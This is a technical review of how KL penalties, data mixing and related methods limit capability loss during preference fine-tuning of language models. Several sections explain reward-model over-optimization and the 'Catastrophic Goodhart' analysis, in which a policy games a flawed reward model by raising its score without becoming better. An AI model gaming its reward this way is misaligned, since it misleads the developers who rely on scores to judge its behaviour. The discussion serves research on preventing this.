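# Regularization choices for keeping capabilities intact during preference fine-tuning

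## Preference fine-tuning, the abilities it can cost, and how the loss is measured

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of several responses is better. Developers use it to make models more helpful, honest or harmless, and it is one of the last steps in building a chat assistant. The same training can make a model worse at things it could already do, such as arithmetic, translation or recalling facts. Regularization techniques aim to keep training from changing a model more than necessary. The main ones in preference fine-tuning are penalizing departure from an earlier model, mixing in older training data, averaging different versions' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and updating only a small set of weights.

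### The training pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It acquires most of its knowledge of facts, languages and code this way, but not a habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, gave the name and then continued with text about Florida's governor, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that had also gone through the later training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

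The next stage is instruction training, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair prompts with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce those responses token by token. Human raters, or sometimes another AI model, then give their preferences between responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to assign each response a single number, which is higher for responses a rater would probably choose.

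In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which uses proximal policy optimization to maximize the learned reward while keeping the language model close to the instruction-trained model. It is kept close because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and the language model can raise its score without getting any better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse responses. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a frozen earlier model as the baseline.

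The starting model is the model just before preference fine-tuning, and θ₀ denotes its weights. It has usually already been through instruction training. The reference model is the frozen model from which a method measures how far the model being trained has moved. It is often, but not always, the starting model.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over possible responses y, it is

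KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one long and one short. The reference model gives each with probability 0.5, and the preference-tuned model gives the long one with probability 0.9 and the short one with probability 0.1. With the tuned model as P, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. With the reference model as P, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

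The order matters more as the change becomes more extreme. If tuning lowers the short response's probability to 0.01, the first figure rises to 0.637 and the second to 1.614. In this example, the first can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693, while the second grows without limit as the short response's probability approaches zero. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally penalizes the first figure, with strength β. Tuning can therefore eliminate a response that the reference model gave half the time, and the penalty for doing so stays bounded.

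KL divergence also depends on the prompts used to measure it. A model may stay close to its reference on the prompts in the preference data and still lose a skill that those prompts don't require, so researchers have to test for lost abilities separately.

### Alignment tax and forgetting

The alignment tax is the drop in existing abilities that alignment training causes. OpenAI observed it in InstructGPT in 2022, when some benchmark scores fell after preference training. Forgetting is the broader term for the loss of an existing ability after any further training.

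A lower benchmark score after training doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model specialized for code that, when asked who was president of the US, might answer and then continue into code, often with more answers embedded in it. Automatic scoring had trouble finding the real answer, so the model appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Much of the apparent loss went away when the researchers added a few worked examples to the prompt to show the expected format. A benchmark score depends on both the model's knowledge and how readily it produces answers in the format the scorer expects, and training can damage either one.

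### Why one average score misleads

Researchers usually check for forgetting by comparing average benchmark accuracy before and after training. This treats questions as interchangeable, but Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compared the pretrained and released instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and estimated, after correcting for guessing, that the model lost 10.8% of the test questions and gained 11.4%. Because the gains offset the losses, the share of questions it knew, by their estimate, barely changed, from 54.5% to 55.1%.

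The losses and gains also varied by subject. On mathematics, the instruct version gained 19.3% of the questions and lost 7.3%. On the tests labelled "culture", it gained 3.9% and lost 25.3%.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example, in which an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, from Alibaba, was trained on legal data. The model's performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. Its scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and on a test of instruction following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, so those two tests alone would not have revealed the loss.

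### Counting the questions that flip

Harmon and colleagues propose tracking each question individually. Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after. Backward transfer (BT) is the share that went from wrong to right. The overall change in accuracy can still be computed as BT − F.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because a model that guesses will flip answers at random. Two models that toss a coin on yes-or-no questions would show 25% forgetting (0.5 × 0.5) with no knowledge involved at all. The correction assumes that on each question the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. With four options, every lucky guess should come with three unlucky ones, so the share of lucky answers is the error rate divided by three, or in general (1 − a)/(k − 1) where a is accuracy. A chance flip needs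 a lucky guess before training and an error after it:

F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post).

Subtracting this from F, and treating any negative result as zero, gives the corrected figure. The formula for backward transfer works the same way.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%. The chance term is (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 0.02, which leaves 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this case, but its own formula yields 8%.)

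The correction is probably too small because it applies the overall error rate after training, 30% here, to questions on which the model had only guessed. If the model still does not know those answers, a new guess will be wrong 75% of the time, and chance would account for 5 of the 10 points instead of 2. Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter one that counts only flips on which repeated runs agree, and the two were highly correlated across tests. This supports using the measure to compare models, but gives less support for using it to estimate the exact size of a loss.

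### How much models forget at each stage

The study covers almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 public benchmarks that split into nearly 100 subject areas. Harmon and colleagues compare each model with the version it came from. They call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above 20%. Their overall totals, corrected for guessing, were as follows.

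| Training stage | Examples | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Qwen2.5 Coder, Qwen2.5 Math | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, Llama 3.1 Instruct | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a pretrained model | QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from an instruct model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
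| Reasoning training from an instruct model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenMath2 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Most of these totals are low or moderate. Larger models tended to forget less. Qwen2.5 Instruct, for example, lost 8.5% at 3 billion parameters and 6.7% at 32 billion. Research on continual learning, which studies models trained on one task after another, has reported more severe forgetting. Harmon and colleagues rate the forgetting as high in seven of the ten earlier studies they list.

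The breadth of the training data likely explains part of the gap. OpenThinker3 and a Nemotron model make a fair comparison because both began as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. OpenThinker3, trained on reasoning problems from a mix of domains, lost 8.4% of questions, while the Nemotron model, trained on code reasoning, lost 17.7%. Some of the loss was due to format, since code-trained models often put their answers in code instead of giving the letter of an option. The researchers regard their results for heavy reasoning training as preliminary. They found no systematic difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning, but the models also differed in data and size.

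In instruction tuning, the losses were concentrated in the task groups labelled "culture" and "knowledge". The culture group has only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films. The knowledge group includes tests of counting objects and understanding short stories. The losses are therefore weak evidence that post-training erodes cultural knowledge in general.

The larger problem is that none of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning. The released instruct models had gone through both supervised and preference training, and the reinforcement learning in the study mostly rewarded correct solutions to problems, not responses that people preferred. Of the ten earlier studies, only two examined preference training specifically. One reported a loss of about 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when DPO followed supervised training. The other found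 what Harmon and colleagues class as medium forgetting after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Forgetting after DPO, ability by ability

*CapTrack* provides the closest look at DPO on its own. Thede and colleagues trained seven instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. They measured the change on 28 benchmarks, grouped by what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They report changes relative to the starting score, so their percentages are not comparable with the shares of questions above.

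In runs with matched amounts of data, domain mix, learning rate and batch size, capability loss averaged about 2.5% with DPO and about 12.7% with instruction training. DPO still changed the models' behavior. In blind comparisons, an AI judge preferred the health advice of models given medical training with DPO to that of their starting models 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The instruction-trained models won at most 42% of such comparisons.

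Losses under DPO varied by ability. Factual knowledge held up well, and the Llama models lost only 1.2% on reasoning, but performance in other languages fell by around 9%. The models also became somewhat more likely to comply with unsafe requests, by 7.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen, though Qwen's increase is no larger than the typical disagreement between AI judges. When DPO followed instruction training, it reversed some of the earlier losses, reducing Llama's deficit in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. In a smaller trial with three models, reinforcement learning against a learned reward caused average losses of around 4%.

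Plain DPO would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The runs included an extra term that rewards the model for keeping the better response probable, and about 60% of the preference data was general material, added partly to protect existing abilities. The models had also gone through preference training before release, so the study measures the loss from a further round rather than the first.

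*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) measures the loss from each stage separately in a different setting, teaching a model new facts. The average score across six benchmarks fell by 0.071, with 0.063 lost during continued pretraining and 0.008 during the preference stage. Here too, half of the training data was general preference data. Both results suggest that the preference stage is often a minor source of forgetting, at least when it includes some protection.

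### Two axes and the trade-off curve

A low forgetting score means little by itself, because a model that learned nothing would have a perfect score. Harmon and colleagues found that Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, forgot 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%, and they suspect that its training had left it largely unchanged. Tests of any method for protecting old abilities should therefore also measure retained alignment, which is how much of the intended behaviour remains when the method is used.

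The purpose of the training determines what counts as retained alignment. Common measures are the preference win rate (how often a judge prefers the new model's response to the starting model's), truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests, and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy). Refusal, for example, is part of the gain if the preference data teach it, but if they teach better legal writing to a model that already refuses harmful requests, weaker refusal is forgetting.

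A model can also lose alignment during preference fine-tuning. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) showed this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on two goals in turn. They counted how often the model favoured the better response in a pair more strongly than it had originally, so 50% means no change. The harmlessness score was 67.0% after training on harmlessness and fell to 61.4% after a second stage on helpfulness. In the opposite order, helpfulness fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. With a different dataset that had a much stronger safety signal, harmlessness stayed at about 96% throughout. These scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed responses, so the text it actually writes could change by more or less.

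Plotting both measurements gives a trade-off curve. Each point is a model trained at one setting, such as one value of β, with alignment gained on the horizontal axis and old abilities kept on the vertical. The curve joins the models that keep the most ability at each level of gain. In an invented example, a model trained with a strong penalty wins 55% of comparisons with the starting model and keeps 99% of the starting model's benchmark score. A weaker penalty gives 65% and 96%, and a very weak one gives 70% and 90%. The starting model is at 50% and 100%.

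A new method with a 65% win rate and 98% retention lies above this curve, so it is a real improvement at that win rate. A method with 99.5% retention but only a 52% win rate may be equivalent to the old penalty at a higher strength. Many reports compare methods at only one setting each, which is often not enough to distinguish these two cases.

Thede and colleagues drew curves of this kind for two protective methods: merging the trained weights with the original ones, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains only small added matrices. With both, every step towards keeping old abilities cost some of the gain on legal tasks. The result is suggestive for preference fine-tuning but no more than that, since these models had gone through instruction training and the horizontal axis was legal performance. (Harmon and colleagues, averaging pairs of models, found that it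 did not reliably reduce forgetting at all.)

The vertical axis of such a curve is usually an average over benchmarks, which has the problems described above. Two models with the same average may have lost quite different abilities, and a developer would not regard them as equally good if one had lost the ability to refuse dangerous requests.

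## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The reference model for the KL penalty is usually the instruction-trained model, although Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) used the KL penalty when training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarize articles and to continue stories in a chosen style. They wanted the penalty to encourage variety, to keep the model in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. They did not list preserving unrelated skills as a reason, which helps explain why the penalty protects those skills only partially.

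### The objective and its optimum

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written π, and the reference model π_ref. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response sampled from the policy, and r is the reward. The strength β sets how much reward one unit of KL costs. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat.

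The best possible policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not generally sum to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

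π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" because it multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward.

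Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

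At β = 1, for example, the unnormalized values are 0.5, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table.

As the policy moves further from the reference, the same increase in reward requires more KL divergence. Going from the reference to the optimum at β = 1 raises the average reward by 0.65 and the KL divergence by 0.32 nats. Going on to the optimum at β = 0.1 raises the reward by another 0.65, but raises the divergence by a further 1.29 nats.

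The formula also shows that the penalty preserves the reference model's relative odds between responses with equal rewards. A reward advantage of β multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by e, or about 2.7. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Real training only approximates this optimum, because the same weights are used for every prompt and training stops after a limited number of steps.

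### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

An exact KL calculation would need the probability of every possible response, which is far too many to list. Training code instead samples responses from the policy and looks up the probability that each model gave to each sampled token. If w is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the three common estimates are

- K1 = −ln w
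- K2 = ½ (ln w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − ln w

The code sums these over the tokens in a response. The estimates below are for the three-response example at β = 1, with each response treated as one token.

| | Probability of sampling it | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
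| Standard deviation | | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL of 0.32, while K2 is slightly off. K1 varies much more from sample to sample and can be negative, even though a KL divergence cannot. An estimate with the right average can still push the model's weights in the wrong direction, so these properties alone are not enough reason to choose K3.

### Placing the estimate in the reward or in the loss

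Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, where it acts as a fixed deduction from a response's score. InstructGPT was trained this way, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers can also add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and differentiate it with respect to the model's weights. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt, popularized this method.

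Putting the KL estimate in the reward produces a different update from putting it in the loss. Changing the policy's weights changes both how often it samples each response and the estimate for a given response, and the correct gradient of the average KL includes both effects. Putting the estimate in the reward captures only the change in sampling. Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step, so putting the estimate in the loss captures only the change in the estimates.

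With K1, the change in the estimates averages out to nothing. Its gradient for a sampled response is ∇ ln π(y), and

Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Using K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. Differentiating it as a term in the loss adds noise and, on average, no penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that several open-source releases differentiate KL estimates this way, and that the result is usually not the gradient of the KL divergence.

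*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K3 in the loss has, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) at each token, rather than that of KL(π‖π_ref). K2 in the loss gives the right gradient for KL(π‖π_ref) at each token, although its value is wrong. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), this holds only while the responses come from the current policy. If they come from a slightly older version, as often happens in large training runs, K2's gradient is also biased, though generally less than those of K1 and K3. That paper proposes a hybrid with K3's value and K2's gradient.

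In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct for the whole response | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
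| K3 | Loss | That of the opposite KL, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better models. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the model had not trained on. With Llama, its scores were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. The reward in these experiments came from checking answers automatically, not from human preferences. The gradient algebra applies to either kind of reward, but the gains may differ in size when the reward comes from human preferences.

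### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β to reach it:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

The clip function keeps the relative error e between −0.2 and 0.2, so β can change by at most 2% per update. If the target is 8 nats and the measured KL is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. At that pace, β takes 35 updates to double.

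An adaptive controller that responds this slowly can let the reward fall during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller, starting from β = 0.05, in which the reward began to fall partway through training. The policy had moved far from the original model, and the penalty had grown large enough to dominate the reward. Without KL control, PPO settled at a higher reward but a much higher KL.

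Lambert writes that practice has since moved back to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term at all. One advantage of a target is that developers can interpret it without knowing the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a β from one project means little in another unless both scale their rewards alike. (Ziegler and colleagues scaled theirs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's responses.)

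### Abilities that the training prompts do not exercise

The KL term is an average over the training prompts, so it can fail to penalize the loss of a skill that those prompts do not require, such as translating Finnish when every prompt is an English request for advice.

The penalty still gives such skills some indirect protection. All of a model's abilities share the same weights, so restraining changes on advice prompts will probably restrain some changes elsewhere. A later section examines evidence that drift on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting. But the connection is loose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a very small, targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL, and that other changes could raise KL without affecting the reward at all.

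Raising β is therefore an inefficient way to protect a skill that the training prompts never use. It restrains every change in the model's behavior on those prompts, including changes developers want, and can protect the skill only as a side effect. When OpenAI raised β for InstructGPT, the lost benchmark scores did not fully recover. Measuring KL on prompts that use the skill is more direct, but it requires collecting those prompts and running the model on them during training.

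### Over-optimization of the reward model

The penalty is also meant to limit over-optimization, in which the policy's score from a flawed reward model keeps rising while its responses get worse.

Gao and colleagues used an artificial set-up because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses in place of people. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

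They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score is 1.5 at a KL of 5 nats, peaks at 1.8 at about 20 nats, and falls to 0.8 at 100 nats.

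Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats), and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). A version of the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it fits the relationship between KL and GPT-4-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

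Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping the run early would have done. If this holds generally, the penalty affects where training ends up on the trade-off between gold reward and KL but does not improve the trade-off. The researchers warn that the result could be especially sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves at each step, even with no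 explicit penalty. The researchers did not measure the abilities the models had before fine-tuning, so two models with the same KL and gold score might have forgotten different amounts.

### How far the preference data can take a model

The best KL budget depends on how good the reward model is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how it should grow with the number of comparisons. In their simplified model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

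σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Gain grows with the square root of KL because the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and picking the best of n produces a KL divergence of roughly ln n nats. This holds for as long as the policy can distinguish better responses from worse ones. The comparisons limit how many responses it can distinguish, and beyond that point allowing more KL brings no benefit and risks over-optimization.

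The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats (ln 10).

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence that returns diminish very quickly than it is for the exact formula. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing responses, without training the policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so developers should not use 2.3 nats as a setting for PPO.

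### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty limits over-optimization only if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as true value plus error and considers errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reward scores of the reference model's responses have a heavy tail, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL by giving responses with extremely high scores slightly more often. If the true value of the responses has a light tail, such a policy is on average no better than the reference model.

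Suppose a policy raises the probability of scores above t to 10/t, which increases the average score by about 10 or more. The KL penalty for this change depends on how rare those scores were originally, which is why the tail of the score distribution matters.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if the old probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
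|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the required KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the target scores become rarer and more extreme, while with the light tail it stays at around 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, and true value is unbounded with a light tail, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Without independence, this can fail even when the error has a light tail. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then mostly go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting hard for score will favor mediocre responses.

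To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, scored 16,000 chat-model outputs with the larger one, and searched for token sequences that the larger one would score unusually highly. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The best sequence from the search was useless for exploiting the reward at low KL divergence, because producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

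There are reasons to doubt that the heavy-tailed failure is common today. The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL exist, but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL would grow during training. Developers can also rule out the failure by using a bounded reward, although clipping would distort tasks in which extreme outcomes matter, such as trading. However, Kwa and colleagues expect problems if developers hold KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler's controller does. Once the reward is high, a policy can raise it further by making its exploits more severe, and it can keep KL at the target by letting its other responses get worse.

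The decline that Gao and colleagues observed probably has another cause. Both groups recognize that independent errors with light tails would not produce it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, because responses that exploit the reward model tend to have features that people dislike. (They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.) A KL penalty can delay that problem, but a better reward model would address it more directly.

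### What the penalty does to alignment and variety

With an accurate reward, a stronger penalty always reduces the alignment gained. In the three-response example, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 2.00 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.76 at β = 10. With a flawed reward, alignment peaks at some intermediate penalty strength. Above that strength, tightening the penalty gives up some alignment to keep the model closer to the reference. Below it, tightening can improve alignment while also keeping the model closer to the reference, because the extra movement was making responses worse. Developers who see old abilities falling should therefore check whether human preference is still rising before they conclude that alignment requires the loss.

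The penalty also helps keep responses varied. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and argues that it makes plain reward maximization a flawed objective. With the penalty, the reference model acts like a prior that the reward updates, and responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

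In practice a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so a small β can remove variety without any gain in quality. Suppose noise makes the scores of two equally good answers differ by 0.1. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 11%. At β = 0.02, it multiplies those odds by 148, and the other answer practically disappears.

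### Reverse and forward KL

Researchers call the standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), reverse KL, and the opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π), forward KL. As in the earlier two-response example, only forward KL grows without limit when the policy's probability approaches zero for a response that the reference model gives.

For the same reward, the optimum under forward KL is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, this gives the three responses probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, close to the reverse KL result. At β = 0.1 they differ sharply. Forward KL leaves response A with 2.5%, while reverse KL leaves it with about 5 chances in a billion. The average reward is 1.92 under forward KL and 2.00 under reverse KL.

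Forward KL is therefore better at keeping alternatives available, which should help both variety and old skills. Developers apply it by sampling responses from the reference model and training the policy to keep them probable, which amounts to supervised training on the reference model's output. But this also preserves bad responses, such as Response A, which had the lowest reward of the three.

### Correctness-conditioned KL

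*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to preserve only the good responses. The method, CoKL, applies to tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. If Z is now the probability that a model answers correctly, forward KL splits into three parts:

The KL divergence KL(π_ref‖π) between the reference model π_ref and the fine-tuned model π is the sum of three terms. The first is the KL divergence between the two models' chances of being correct. The second is the KL divergence between their distributions over correct responses, multiplied by Z_ref, the reference model's chance of being correct. The third is the KL divergence between their distributions over incorrect responses, multiplied by 1 − Z_ref.

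CoKL applies the KL penalty only to the relative probabilities of correct responses. Suppose the reference model is right 40% of the time and training raises this to 80%, without changing the relative odds among correct answers or among incorrect ones. The full forward KL is then 0.38 nats, while the CoKL penalty is zero.

The same paper proves that full KL limits accuracy whenever the reference model is imperfect. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy in this example is right 63% of the time under forward KL and 64% under reverse KL. Under CoKL it is right 100% of the time and keeps the reference model's mix of correct answers. In a small simulation with 12 correct actions out of 200, CoKL covered more of the distinct correct actions than the other penalties when the methods were compared at about 96% accuracy.

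The main experiment trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics and then on general chat, with a learned reward model scoring the chat responses. Before the chat stage, the researchers took 512 mathematics prompts and stored eight responses to each from the mathematics-trained model. During chat training, CoKL made the stored correct answers more probable and subtracted a matching term for correct answers that the current model produced, so that it constrained only the mix of correct answers. When the current model got all eight attempts at a prompt wrong, there was nothing to subtract, and the update only made the stored correct answers more probable. This happened for 16% of prompt groups with the smallest model and 3% with the largest.

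Each cell below gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, followed by the chat reward. Chat rewards are on an arbitrary scale.

| Method during chat training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No KL | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
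| Forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

Without any KL term, chat training almost eliminated the smallest model's mathematical ability. Every version of forward KL recovered much of the loss, with little or no drop in chat reward for the two larger models. CoKL adds much less. Its mathematics scores are within half a point of those from forward KL on correct answers only. Its chat reward is 5 points higher for the smallest model, but only 1.4 points higher at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.2 at 4 billion, differences that could easily be noise.

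The experiment never tested the ordinary penalty in preference training, so the poor results for reverse KL do not count against that penalty. All of the KL methods applied only to the stored mathematics prompts, not to the chat prompts. The researchers also chose β using only the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which may be why reverse KL did worse than no KL at 4 billion parameters. The proofs about accuracy assume that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, so they do not explain these results.

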